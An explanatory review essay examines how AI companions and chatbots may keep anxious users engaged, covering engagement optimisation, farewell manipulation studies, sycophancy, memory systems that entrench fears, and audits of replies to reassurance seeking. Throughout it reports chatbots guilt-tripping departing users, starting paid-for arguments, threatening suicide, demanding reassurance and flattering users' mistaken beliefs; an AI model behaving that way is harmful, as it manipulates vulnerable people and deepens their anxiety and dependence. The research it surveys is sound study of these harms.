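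Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so it decided to trust the users. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted on its community forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

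The episode is good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot that serves them badly, at least for a few days. It is weaker evidence about time spent, because the reward OpenAI blamed was approval. OpenAI did not report whether anyone became more anxious or dependent while the update was live.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, argues that using ratings or user tests as feedback will always push a model towards sycophancy. That may be too sweeping. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Irvine and colleagues got better results from training their system to avoid poorly rated replies than from training it to pursue top ratings. Complaints may therefore be safer to learn from than praise, although the Irvine test measured only conversation length.

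### What companies have disclosed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good, and to publish the known limitations of its updates. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) goes further and states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

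This commitment is useful but narrow. It does not rule out rewarding return visits or approval, for example. The company's 2025 account also lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at when it tests a new model on a small group of users. If it releases the versions that people use more, it is selecting for use to some extent, even if it never rewards use in training.

Meta's paper is the most informative disclosure so far, and it describes deliberate optimisation for engagement. Chai Research says on its website that it trains "language models optimized for entertainment". For the industry as a whole, Nie and colleagues write that the development of conversational models "remains largely opaque", with little systematic documentation.

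### Features that hold people without any training

A company can make a companion hard to leave without training the model. It can write neediness into the persona, send notifications, or charge for closer relationships, as Replika does.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, nearly all aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The participants used a wide range of products, including Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and the Chinese app Maoxiang.

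Many of the participants' companions ended almost every reply with another question. One man told his companion he felt a bit down, and after some kind words he said he felt better. The companion then asked him to describe exactly how he felt now, and added that it had all the time in the world for him. Another participant was visiting her real-life boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

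One woman's companion chatbot used to start arguments and then block her until she won it back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day, and the arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more to make up with it. The company earned money from arguments its own product had started, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it planned this.

In one case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. She said the threat scared her and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. But another user had created the companion, basing it on a character in a novel who has a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the story rather than from any effort to keep her as a user.

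Chen and Hiniker conclude that these companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows that companions sometimes behave this way, but not why. They recruited participants partly through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. The study also didn't measure anxiety or dependence. Some companions were more supportive of human contact than the conclusion implies. When one participant said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, but added that she would always have the companion in the meantime.

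### What happens when users say goodbye

The farewell is the easiest of these moments to study, because the user has clearly said they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11% to 23%. It rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest.

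The researchers then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers judged the companion's last reply emotionally manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellness.

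The average depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to manipulate anyone. Of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, about 80 appealed to guilt about abandoning the companion, and about 50 described physically stopping the user.

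It is also unclear how much of this the companies chose. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of these may have had possessive personalities because users wanted that. This explanation fits the Replika figure less well, because Replika is built around one supportive companion.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied the companion's reply, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app.

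| The companion's reply | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

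Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. Hinting at something unsaid worked best and did not make readers want to quit more, so a company that tracked complaints would have little reason to remove it. In a third experiment, this tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed in the conversation after a manipulative reply, but enjoyment did not. Many stayed out of politeness. Among 250 people who kept writing after such a reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

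The headline finding is that manipulation can raise engagement up to 14-fold, but the baseline was very low because almost nobody stayed after a plain goodbye. The best tactic gained the company about 80 seconds. The experiments measured time, messages and words with a companion that people had just met, so they can't show whether someone who hears such appeals every night becomes dependent or anxious.

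An anxious user might react more strongly, especially one with a high intolerance of uncertainty. If the woman decides to go to bed and then reads that there is one more thing, she may find it harder than most people would to put the phone away. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Companions that ask for reassurance

Some companions reverse the reassurance cycle and seek reassurance from the user. One of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion every morning that she loved him. He then asked whether she meant it or only wanted him for what he provided, and kept asking no matter how she answered. She concluded that "deep down he was really insecure".

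Such a relationship can make a user anxious even if she was calm at the start. The companion's message suggests that someone is suffering because of her. She feels guilty, so she reassures it, and the guilt eases. This is negative reinforcement again, but here she gets relief by giving reassurance. She may also start to worry about the companion when she is busy, because every absence could lead to more questions. In Barkhuff's collection of posts, someone was already worried about having hurt a Character.AI character's feelings.

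De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". People tend to look after anyone who seems distressed, and this tendency is separate from their tendency to seek comfort for themselves. A companion that both comforts the user and appears to need comfort is harder to leave, because leaving means losing a source of support and seeming to abandon someone. He predicts that the appeals will work best on people who are already attached.

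Research on Replika supports part of this account. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), which Chen and Hiniker cite, analysed Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. Some users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to, and the researchers regarded this as a distinctive feature of emotional dependence on it. The posts can't show how common the experience was, and people who felt at ease with Replika had less reason to write about their mental health.

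The farewell experiments fit this theory less well. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, and replies in which the companion claimed to exist only for the user kept people for less time than any other manipulative reply. De Freitas and colleagues had reasonably expected guilt to matter little between strangers, but this leaves the theory untested where it matters most, among people who have used a companion for months. Someone would need to run a similar experiment with them and measure their anxiety between conversations.

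### Whether people stay because it helps

Companies can reply that people return to things that do them good, as patients return to a good therapist. Chai's results give this some support, since the reward models that did most to bring people back took account of whether users were satisfied with a reply. But people caught in the reassurance cycle also return, so companies can't tell from a count of visits which users are being helped.

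A company's incentives also depend on how it makes money. De Freitas and colleagues note that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and that every app they audited except Flourish sold premium extras. Each additional message gives an app with advertising another chance to show an ad. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from a longer chat and must pay for the computing power, so it should care mainly about renewals. A daily message limit, like the one in the quarrelling companion's app, makes money from people who pay because they can't bear to wait until the next day.

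OpenAI now has mixed incentives in running ChatGPT. In January 2026 it announced plans to test advertisements for American adults on ChatGPT's free tier and $8-a-month subscription, and in May it said it would extend the trial to five more countries. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy ahead of profit if its training served advertising. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT's training does so, but outsiders cannot check.

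Needy behaviour can also appear without any obvious commercial reason. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one man in a relationship with ChatGPT mentioned being tired of studying, and the chatbot's reply included a question about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. If OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, this behaviour may have come from the role he had given the model, or from the many love stories in its training text. Critics who infer a company's motives from what its chatbot writes may therefore sometimes be wrong.

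A harder problem for this position is that removing the incentive might not help the woman much. A companion whose maker gained nothing from her attention could still answer her third question as quickly and kindly as her first. Armstrong's patient Hailey had sought reassurance from other people before she used ChatGPT. Such a habit can start without engagement optimisation, though optimisation could easily make it worse by favouring replies that invite another question.

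### Which disclosures would decide it

Companies hold most of the evidence that could settle this argument. They could say which signals they reward, how much weight each one has, and what counts as success. Details like Meta's ten-minute window matter because a user who reads a helpful reply and goes to sleep counts as someone who did not continue. Companies would also need to say whether they choose personas, notifications and farewell messages based on how many people come back.

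Knowing the reward would still not show how it affects users. For that, companies would have to publish how anxiety and dependence changed in the tests they already use to measure engagement. Meta typically gives a new model to 10% of its traffic and compares it with another 10%. If it asked a random sample of both groups to complete the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire and a dependence questionnaire, and followed them for a few months instead of a week, it could find out whether the versions people use more also leave them better off. If they do, the case against engagement optimisation would be much weaker. If people came back more often while their anxiety stayed the same or rose, companies could no longer cite retention as a sign of benefit.

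The results would need to be reported separately for people who were anxious at the start, since an average could hide harm to a small group, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Figures on how much revenue comes from the heaviest users would also help, because a company that earns most of its money from a few heavy users has a stronger reason to keep them talking than one whose income is spread evenly.

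## What is missing when the user's account is all the chatbot has

Even if no company rewarded engagement, the woman's companion would know only what she told it about her email. Some clinicians object to this as much as to the endless reassurance, because they think anxious people need a perspective that draws on something other than their own account and wishes. In *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, a commentary without new data, Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill worry that a chatbot may tirelessly validate distorted thoughts that a good therapist would challenge. Other researchers have tested parts of this claim.

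### What friends and therapists add

A friend who knows the manager, or who sees the woman every day, has facts that a companion chatbot gets only if she types them in. Any chatbot limited to what the user writes has this gap. Access to her email or calendar would narrow it, but would take away some of her privacy and her manager's.

A friend may also remember how earlier fears turned out. A companion chatbot that doesn't is limited by its design, since the company could have it keep a list of past fears and their outcomes. Many outcomes would still be missing, because people write when they are worried and have little reason to report back that nothing happened. The chatbot would collect more of them if it asked the next day what had happened.

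Friends also have interests of their own. A friend who also likes the woman's manager has a reason to question her version of events. A persona can imitate this, but the companion has nothing at stake in how she gets on with her manager. Limiting the companion's patience is much easier and may take only an instruction.

Like a chatbot, a therapist usually hears only one side and hasn't met the other people involved, such as the patient's manager. She can see the patient's face and notice missed appointments, but much of her help comes from treating the account as one version of events that may be mistaken. A chatbot could treat a user's account the same way, but whether it does depends on its training, persona and memory.

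### How a fear becomes a premise

In another invented example, Owen texts his old friend Ruth on Sunday to suggest dinner. She normally answers within a day, but this time she doesn't. He talks to his companion chatbot about it on three evenings.

| Evening | What Owen writes | What the reply takes as given | The note that the software saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ruth hasn't answered, and he thinks she is annoyed with him | She hasn't answered, which could have many causes | "Ruth is annoyed with Owen and not answering." |
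| Wednesday | She has posted a photo, so she must have seen his message | She is annoyed | "Ruth is ignoring Owen." |
| Friday | Should he say something, or let the friendship go? | She has rejected him | "Owen is losing his friend Ruth." |

On Monday the software shortened Owen's message and dropped the words "he thinks". By Friday he no longer asked whether Ruth had rejected him, so the companion could give a kind and sensible answer to his question while treating the rejection as settled. Each reply was reasonable given the text the model received, but that text was mostly Owen's earlier accounts and notes based on them. He knew only that Ruth hadn't answered and that she had posted a photo. Her mother had gone into hospital on Sunday, and a mutual friend could have told him.

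Repetition can make a worry seem more probable without any new evidence. Suppose Owen starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Ruth wants to end the friendship, and that she is twice as likely to stay silent if she does as if she doesn't. Her silence should then raise his estimate to about 18%. If he treats each evening's retelling of the same silence as new evidence of equal strength, his estimate reaches 31% on the second evening and 47% on the third. The mutual friend's news that Ruth's mother is in hospital would bring it back to roughly 10%, because Ruth would then probably be silent either way.

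### Evidence on memory

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored memories have this effect. They used language models to write conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked five models a related question, giving them either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They mainly measured how often a model that answered correctly without this context gave the user's wrong answer with it.

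On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched about 6% of the time with the full conversation and between 18% and 41% with only the notes. On science and medicine the increase was much smaller, from about 1% to 3 or 4%. Owen's worry is probably closer to the moral questions, since the model can't look up what Ruth is thinking in a textbook.

The researchers mainly blame the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the chatbot's corrections. With a system called Mem0, models switched on 44% of moral questions when the chatbot in the original conversation had supported the user, and on 42% when it had disagreed. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 7%. So by Friday, the memory may not include Monday's sensible reply to Owen that people fail to answer texts for all sorts of reasons. The memory would probably change if he reported that Ruth had been at the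 hospital, but he would have to come back and say so.

His question on Friday is also risky because it is open-ended. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with clearly false or extreme beliefs stored in their memory. The models usually reinforced the stored belief when the new question was open-ended.

Tests with real users' conversations have had more mixed results. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They added either a student's full chats or a short profile drawn from them, and counted replies that found no fault with the narrator.

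With the profile, such replies became about 45 percentage points more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. With the full chats, the increases were only 12, 2 and 4 points. This fits the finding that a summary can do more harm than the whole conversation. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the gap. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

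*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Meta, with 14 models and 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. The test counted only inappropriate agreement, so a model could endorse a true claim without penalty. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the user's profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2 to 4 points higher than with no context.

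The profile's effect varied widely by model, adding 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the rate ranged from under 1% to 48% across models, so a company's choice of model may matter more than its decision to store a profile. The users were synthetic, and none of these memory tests measured anxiety, loneliness or dependence. The tests show how a companion might come to treat Owen's fear as a fact, but not how he would respond.

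### Mutual belief amplification

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that the user's belief and the chatbot's replies strengthen each other. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot goes along with it. The user takes this as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. They call the result a "single-person echo chamber".

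A set of 300 simulated conversations, each ten turns long, illustrates the idea. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies, with a coefficient of 0.45. More paranoid replies also predicted more paranoid messages from the user, though this link was slightly weaker, with a coefficient of 0.37.

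The simulation assumes much of what it is meant to show. The researchers instructed the simulated users to display different degrees of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They chose these personas to represent what a chatbot might become after a long conversation, so the simulation can't show that ordinary chatbots become this way on their own. It also assumes that the beliefs a language model expresses while playing a suspicious person change as a real person's would. Nothing happens outside the conversation, so no one else, such as a colleague, can offer the user another explanation.

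GPT-4o-mini's replies became more paranoid when the user's messages did. This is the more believable half of the result because the researchers were testing a real chatbot model. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulating users reveals little about human thinking and that many aspects of their proposal are speculative. Their main concern is delusional belief, whereas Owen has an ordinary fear that he may drop as soon as Ruth calls.

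### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence with human participants comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than the humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

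The researchers then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

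Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This is close to what critics mean by a missing outside perspective. Lack of information can't explain the difference, because both chatbots had only the participant's account.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, says that the researchers told one chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This weakens the comparison, because some of the difference may come from people taking criticism to heart. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

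Participants were 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions, but that is not the same as depending on it to manage their feelings. The experiments did not measure anxiety or loneliness.

It is also unclear what taking Owen's side would mean. The companion could agree with his belief that Ruth has rejected him, or it could tell him what he wants to hear, that she surely hasn't. Cheng and colleagues would count either reply as sycophancy if it merely affirmed him, since their definition covers telling people who think they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. A companion could therefore strengthen an anxious user's fear in one reply and reassure them in the next.

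### Whether warmth makes this worse

De Freitas and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a formal one and found that warmth seems to be what makes a companion relieve loneliness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth also has drawbacks. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

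| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general ability, so the training hadn't broadly damaged them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth itself caused the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

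This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone made no difference to how far a sycophantic reply swayed people. But they varied only the tone of the advice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training a model to sound warmer also changes what it says. A companion's warmth may therefore do harm mainly by changing what it says, in which case a company could in principle keep the tone and correct the content. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but did not test this.

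Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different method. They trained a small Llama model using another model as the judge, which they instructed to favour either a value or its opposite. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Favouring the value raised inappropriate agreement from 37% to 40% on average. The largest increase was 6 percentage points, for supportiveness. With 20 values chosen at random, favouring the value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it, so friendly-sounding goals don't always increase it.

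Both studies measured models' responses and did not test whether a warmer companion leaves anyone more anxious. Ibrahim and colleagues also used questions with correct answers, whereas the companion could not look up an answer to Owen's question about Ruth. But Ibrahim and colleagues did find early signs that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

### Friends who go over it again and again

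Friends may not be much less sycophantic than chatbots. In a letter to *Science* about the work by Cheng and colleagues, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University pointed out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defend comparing chatbots with people who have no stake in the dispute, because users often regard a chatbot as a neutral outsider. They accept that people close to the user might answer differently, but say it is an open question whether the gap between chatbots and people would then be larger or smaller. Their results therefore don't show that Owen's companion would take his side more than his best friend would.

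Research on co-rumination gives more reason for doubt. Amanda Rose's *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002) introduced the term for excessive discussion of problems between friends, such as going over the same events, speculating about causes and dwelling on bad feelings. In her survey of 608 schoolchildren, those who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

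Rose and two colleagues then followed 813 pupils for six months in a study published in 2007. Girls who co-ruminated more at the start later reported closer friendships and more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Boys who co-ruminated more also reported closer friendships, but not more symptoms. Young people who were already distressed tended to co-ruminate more later, so the influence seems to run both ways. The study was observational, and its questionnaires measured symptoms, not diagnosed disorders.

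Human company doesn't guarantee an outside perspective. Unlike a companion chatbot, a friend may know Ruth, can see how Owen looks and has a life of her own, but she may still co-ruminate with him, spending the evening helping him work out what the silence means. The girls' results also show that the same conversations can bring people closer while making them more anxious, so a user's fondness for a chatbot doesn't prove that it helps.

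The comparison doesn't show that companions are harmless, however. Two friends who co-ruminate at least end up with a closer friendship, and either may eventually want to talk about something else. A companion can go over Ruth's silence with Owen every night, and he gains no friend who might invite him out or mention that Ruth's mother is ill.

### When a chatbot does offer another view

A chatbot that hears only one side of a story doesn't have to accept it. With no more information than it had on Friday, Owen's companion could have pointed out that he knew only that Ruth hadn't answered. It could also have asked whether she had ever gone quiet before, mentioned illness, a busy week or an overlooked message as other explanations, and suggested asking someone who sees her regularly.

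Some models already resist the user's account fairly well, as the low rates for the best models in the test at Meta show. Memory can also help the user. When a user had expressed a correct belief, the memory systems tested by Bensal and colleagues led models that had been wrong to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions. A note that Owen's last three fears about friends did not come true might be just as influential.

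People seem to be poor judges of whether they have received an outside perspective. Some users say a chatbot gives them a fairer view than their friends do, and a friend who fears a row may well be less frank. Dohnány and colleagues mention people who credit chatbots with insights free of judgement, and one Replika user in Guingrich and Graziano's survey said the companion sometimes corrected them. But in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the chatbot objective, fair or unbiased about as often when it was instructed to side with them as when it was instructed to disagree.

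Even good alternative explanations can add to a very anxious user's worry. If Owen has a high intolerance of uncertainty, four other explanations for Ruth's silence give him four more things to check. Armstrong's patient Hailey was already asking ChatGPT what a boyfriend had meant by a text, and a better list of possible meanings might only have given her more to ask about. Contacting Ruth can also become reassurance seeking if Owen texts her every day to find out whether she is angry. A companion would probably do better to suggest that he write to her once and wait for the answer, and to decline to guess what she will say.

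## How chatbots actually reply to anxious users

Much of the argument so far depends on how chatbots reply when an anxious person asks for comfort. Clinicians who worry about the reassurance cycle expect chatbots to reassure people every time, while the Reddit posts that Barkhuff collected describe both endless reassurance and refusals. In 2026 several groups of researchers checked, either by sending chatbots anxious messages or by analysing real conversations. None of them measured whether using a chatbot changed anyone's anxiety, loneliness or dependence, so passing or failing one of their tests doesn't show whether a reply is harmful.

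### Single replies to requests for reassurance

The most direct test is a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026). Wang collected about 1,900 posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, OCD, relationships and careers by searching for phrases such as "please reassure me" and "my doctor said but". GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then picked out 959 posts whose writers were seeking reassurance rather than information or a chance to vent. Three people also labelled 100 of the posts and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well as they agreed with each other.

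Wang chose 360 of these posts, a third about threats to health or safety, a third about decisions, and a third about relationships or being a bad person. After removing greetings and other traces of Reddit, Wang sent each post to four general-purpose models and had GPT-5.4 check the replies for eight kinds of behaviour. In theory, the first four in the table keep the reassurance cycle going and the last four interrupt it. A reply could show several at once.

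| What the reply does | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives more certainty than the facts allow | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Tells the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeps the user talking or analysing | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Treats the fear or self-blame as justified | 23% | 35% | 46% | 32% |
| Admits what it can't know | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
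| Helps the user reason for themselves | 51% | 46% | 26% | 34% |
| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |
| Steers the user towards coping with the distress | 51% | 29% | 56% | 52% |

All four models usually gave people the certainty they asked for. Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download, tended to settle the question and stop, while GPT-5.4 and Claude, which are commercial, were more cautious but usually kept the conversation open. One 21-year-old was terrified of developing ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and asked whether thinking about it could cause it. GPT-5.4 said it could not, explained that reassurance helps for a moment before health anxiety creates a need for more, and then offered to go through the person's symptoms to see whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS.

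Claude was the most likely to point out reassurance seeking, but it did so in only 38% of its replies, even though Wang had selected posts in which the pattern was fairly obvious. When someone leaving a ten-year relationship asked for confirmation that this wasn't a mistake, Claude declined to give it and suggested that the need for outside approval might be part of the problem.

The models' replies also varied with the subject of the worry. They were most likely to tell users what to do when asked about decisions, and most likely to endorse a fear or a harsh self-judgement when users asked about relationships or their own character. When the worry was about health or safety, the models more often steered users towards coping, though they still gave a good deal of certainty.

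These rates probably exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.4's statement that thinking about ALS can't cause it counted as excessive certainty, but it is true, and a doctor would say the same. Wang also counted a behaviour however faintly it appeared, reasoning that even mild reassurance might be enough to keep someone in the cycle. GPT-5.4 graded its own replies and its competitors', and the three people who checked the selection of posts did not check the labels on the replies.

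The test also covers only one reply to each post, whereas the clinicians object mainly to repeated reassurance. Some of Wang's posts mention earlier reassurance, but the models never answered the same person twice. The models also had minimal instructions, no persona and no memory of the user, so the results describe general assistants better than companion chatbots.

Wang modelled the labels partly on INTIMA, a 2026 benchmark by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite. INTIMA sorts replies by whether they encourage a companion-like bond, maintain boundaries or do neither. It doesn't single out reassurance, which a reply can give even while maintaining boundaries. For example, a model could remind the woman with the email that it is only a program and then tell her three times that her job is safe.

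### Whole conversations with simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit of what happens as a conversation goes on. In its method, called SIM-VAIL, one language model plays the user, another replies as the chatbot, and a third judges the result. The simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance, becoming dependent on the chatbot or winning approval for something risky.

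The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten exchanges, but the simulated user could end it early once the chatbot had clearly failed. The judge scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including self-harm, sycophancy, dependence, and loops of avoidance and reassurance. One broad score, for "concerning behaviour", ran from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

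By this broad score, the chatbots did worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Among the six aims, seeking reassurance raised the least concern. The chatbots did worse when users tried to become dependent on them, wanted help with something risky, or presented an extreme state as admirable. They also did worse with simulated OCD users who wanted to make the chatbot a main source of comfort or asked for help making rituals more efficient.

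Concern rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for OCD and insecure attachment than for mania and psychosis. In about 500 conversations, at least one reply scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first such reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue from there. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, and the gap did not clearly shrink. One better reply therefore seems to have a small but lasting effect.

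The researchers also rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply to put less pressure on the chatbot, and the reply improved. Some of the rise in concern may therefore come from the simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to steer chatbots towards a safety failure. Real users seldom set out to do that, although someone acting on a compulsion may push just as hard.

To check the automated judge, 27 doctors rated a sample of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors did not agree very well with each other. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did. The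 doctors also rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine.

The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest score possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. The main limitation for this debate is that none of the simulated users had generalised anxiety disorder, social anxiety or health anxiety, so the OCD results have to serve as a proxy for all three. The researchers also tested the models directly rather than through companion apps, which may add personas, memory and safety filters.

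### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Wang found that chatbots usually reassure people, while Weilnhammer and colleagues found the least cause for concern when users wanted reassurance. Both results can be right because the studies counted different things.

Suppose the woman asks a third time whether she will lose her job, and the chatbot kindly replies that she certainly won't. Under Wang's scheme this is excessive certainty, even if the wording is mild. On SIM-VAIL's broad score it would probably rate close to 1, because that score measures conduct such as deceiving the user, endorsing harmful actions or severe sycophancy. A ranking based on that score will put reassurance near the bottom, since telling someone with mania to stop sleeping is much more dangerous. "Lowest concern" in SIM-VAIL is relative to cases like that, and doesn't mean that the chatbots handled reassurance seeking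 as a therapist would.

Claude's results show how much the two scales differ. Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly perfectly in SIM-VAIL, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave excessive certainty in 68% of its replies in Wang's study. The newer version may be worse, but the difference in scoring is a much more likely explanation.

The studies also used different judges (GPT-5.4 in one, two Claude models in the other) and different kinds of prompt. Wang's prompts came from real people asking for reassurance. In SIM-VAIL, the reassurance category also included a user with mania who asked whether sleep and medication were necessary, and a depressed user who wanted to hear that cancelling plans was wise.

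SIM-VAIL used longer conversations, but the rise in concern from one exchange to the next can't show whether repeated reassurance was building up, because the judge rated each exchange without seeing the others. The scores for whole conversations did take repetition into account, and one of the 13 measures was designed to detect reassurance loops. But the finding that OCD and reassurance caused least concern comes from the broad score. The researchers have published their transcripts and ratings, so anyone could check the reassurance-loop scores for the simulated users with OCD.

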